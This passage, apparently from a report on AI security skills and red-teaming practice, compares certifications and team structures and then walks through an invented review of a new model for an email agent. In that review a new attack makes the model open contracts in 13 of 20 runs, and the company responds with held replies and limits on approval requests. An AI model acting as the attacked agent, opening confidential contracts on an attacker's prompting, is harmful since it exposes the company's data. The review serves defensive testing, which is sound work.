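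ISC2 is developing its own certificate. In July, it said that the profession had no globally recognised way to validate expertise in AI security (*Cybersecurity professionals are invited to help establish a global standard*, 2026). Axios reported that ISC2 would spend the next five months deciding what the certificate should cover and whom it was for (*New credential aims to measure AI security skills*, 2026). ISC2 had already explained in April how its existing exams include AI security (ISC2, 2026).

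ISACA's *How AAISM Can Differentiate Information Security Managers* argues that learning on the job is fragmented and tends to be reactive. That is plausible, since employees may learn only about the attacks their employer has faced. But ISACA sells the AAISM certification as the alternative, and passing an exam doesn't show that someone will do better work afterwards. A fair study would give certified and uncertified staff the same agent with planted weaknesses and count how many each group found. It would also have to test both groups before the certification course, because the better testers may be more likely to take it.

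### Who should learn what

Companies can teach machine learning to security staff, teach security to machine-learning staff, or put both in one team. OffSec supports the first option, arguing that penetration testers already have the adversarial mindset that AI red teaming needs. Bullwinkel and colleagues succeeded with simple attacks, which gives this argument some support. However, the mindset alone didn't help the students with the poisoning exercise, and the analysts who trusted machine-learning libraries show that security experience can lead to wrong assumptions.

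The professionals in Kakkad and colleagues' study commonly recommended training for machine-learning engineers. These engineers choose the data and the training method, so they can prevent some weaknesses before testing begins. Kakkad and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Mink and colleagues, who interviewed 21 people and found that lack of exposure to attacks and testing tools was a major obstacle. Training could fix that, but engineers would still have deadlines and want their own models to pass.

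One of the professionals recommended "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a related approach, violet teaming, to connect finding problems with fixing them. Microsoft's history offers some support for joint work. In 2002 the company stopped developing new software for two months and paired security experts with developers to fix known flaws. This work led to its secure development process. Kumar and colleagues report that 45 per cent fewer vulnerabilities were found in Windows Vista than in Windows XP, and 91 per cent fewer in SQL Server 2005 than in the 2000 version. The products also differed in other ways, so the process may not explain the whole reduction.

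All three options can leave out people who understand the harm. A doctor, for example, may recognise dangerous advice that a security tester or machine-learning engineer would miss. The 22 people interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) all had backgrounds in computer science, and only three came from industry. The researchers chose them through published work on red teaming, so company testers who don't publish were less likely to take part. *Organization Matters* (2025) found a wider range of jobs in 17 interviews in China, including outsourced testers, product managers and a specialist in crisis management.

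None of this evidence directly compares the results of the three options. The best choice for the email agent is probably a joint team for design and repair, with a separate tester for the final review. Each team member needs some knowledge of the other fields, but nobody has to master all of them. A small company could hire an outside tester for a few days.

### Reviewing a new model for the email agent

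Suppose the supplier offers a new version of the agent's model. The company's contract lets it keep the old version for now, so it can compare the two before deciding whether to switch. The company gives each person a specific job and decides in advance who can stop the release. The figures in this example are invented.

| Person | Job in the review | Power over the release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager responsible for the agent | Sets the claims and pass marks before testing | Approves or refuses it |
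| Machine-learning engineer | Compares the versions and asks the supplier what changed | Can refuse to certify the test results, which blocks approval |
| Customer-service employee | Judges the replies without knowing which version wrote them | Advises the manager |
| Security tester | Repeats old attacks and looks for new ones | Can stop it alone |
| Operations analyst | Checks the logs, alerts and return to the old version | Can stop it if these fail, and can suspend the agent later |

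Only the managing director can overrule a stop, and must give written reasons. At Microsoft, the red team finds risks and the product teams fix them. This separation helps keep testers independent, but a company still has to decide whether a tester's findings can delay a product.

The engineer runs both versions on 3,000 recent emails. The old version gives 36 bad replies and the new one gives 30. The new version fixes 27 of the old version's bad replies but gives bad replies to 21 emails that the old version handled well. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 27 to 21 would occur nearly half the time, so this result is only weak evidence that the new version is better.

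The engineer then sorts the changed replies by language. Only 120 of the 3,000 emails are in Finnish, but 14 of the 21 newly bad replies are to Finnish emails, and none of the 27 improved replies are. Searching many groups can turn up a pattern by chance, so the engineer tests both versions on another 200 Finnish emails. The old version answers five badly and the new one 24, which confirms the problem. For the other languages, the new version is probably a real improvement.

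The security tester repeats 40 earlier attacks, and none leaks a contract. A new attack makes the model open a contract in 13 of 20 runs. The release program holds the reply every time, so the agent still satisfies the company's claim about leaks.

The tester stops the release anyway. At that success rate, someone who sends 100 such emails a day would create about 65 approval requests a day, compared with about 14 from ordinary mail. With that many requests, tired employees may approve some without reading them, a danger the company had already identified in its assurance case.

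The company changes the program around the model so that the agent stops answering a sender after three held replies and an employee takes over. The tester repeats the attack to check that the limit works, and also tries the attack from several addresses. Because an attacker could keep changing addresses, the company adds a daily limit on approval requests from all unknown senders combined. The tester then lifts the stop.

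The manager approves the new version for every language except Finnish. An employee will answer the Finnish emails, about 40 a day, which will take a little over three hours at five minutes each. The manager accepts this workload until the supplier provides a version that passes the Finnish test. The operations analyst keeps the old model ready in case the new one has to be withdrawn.
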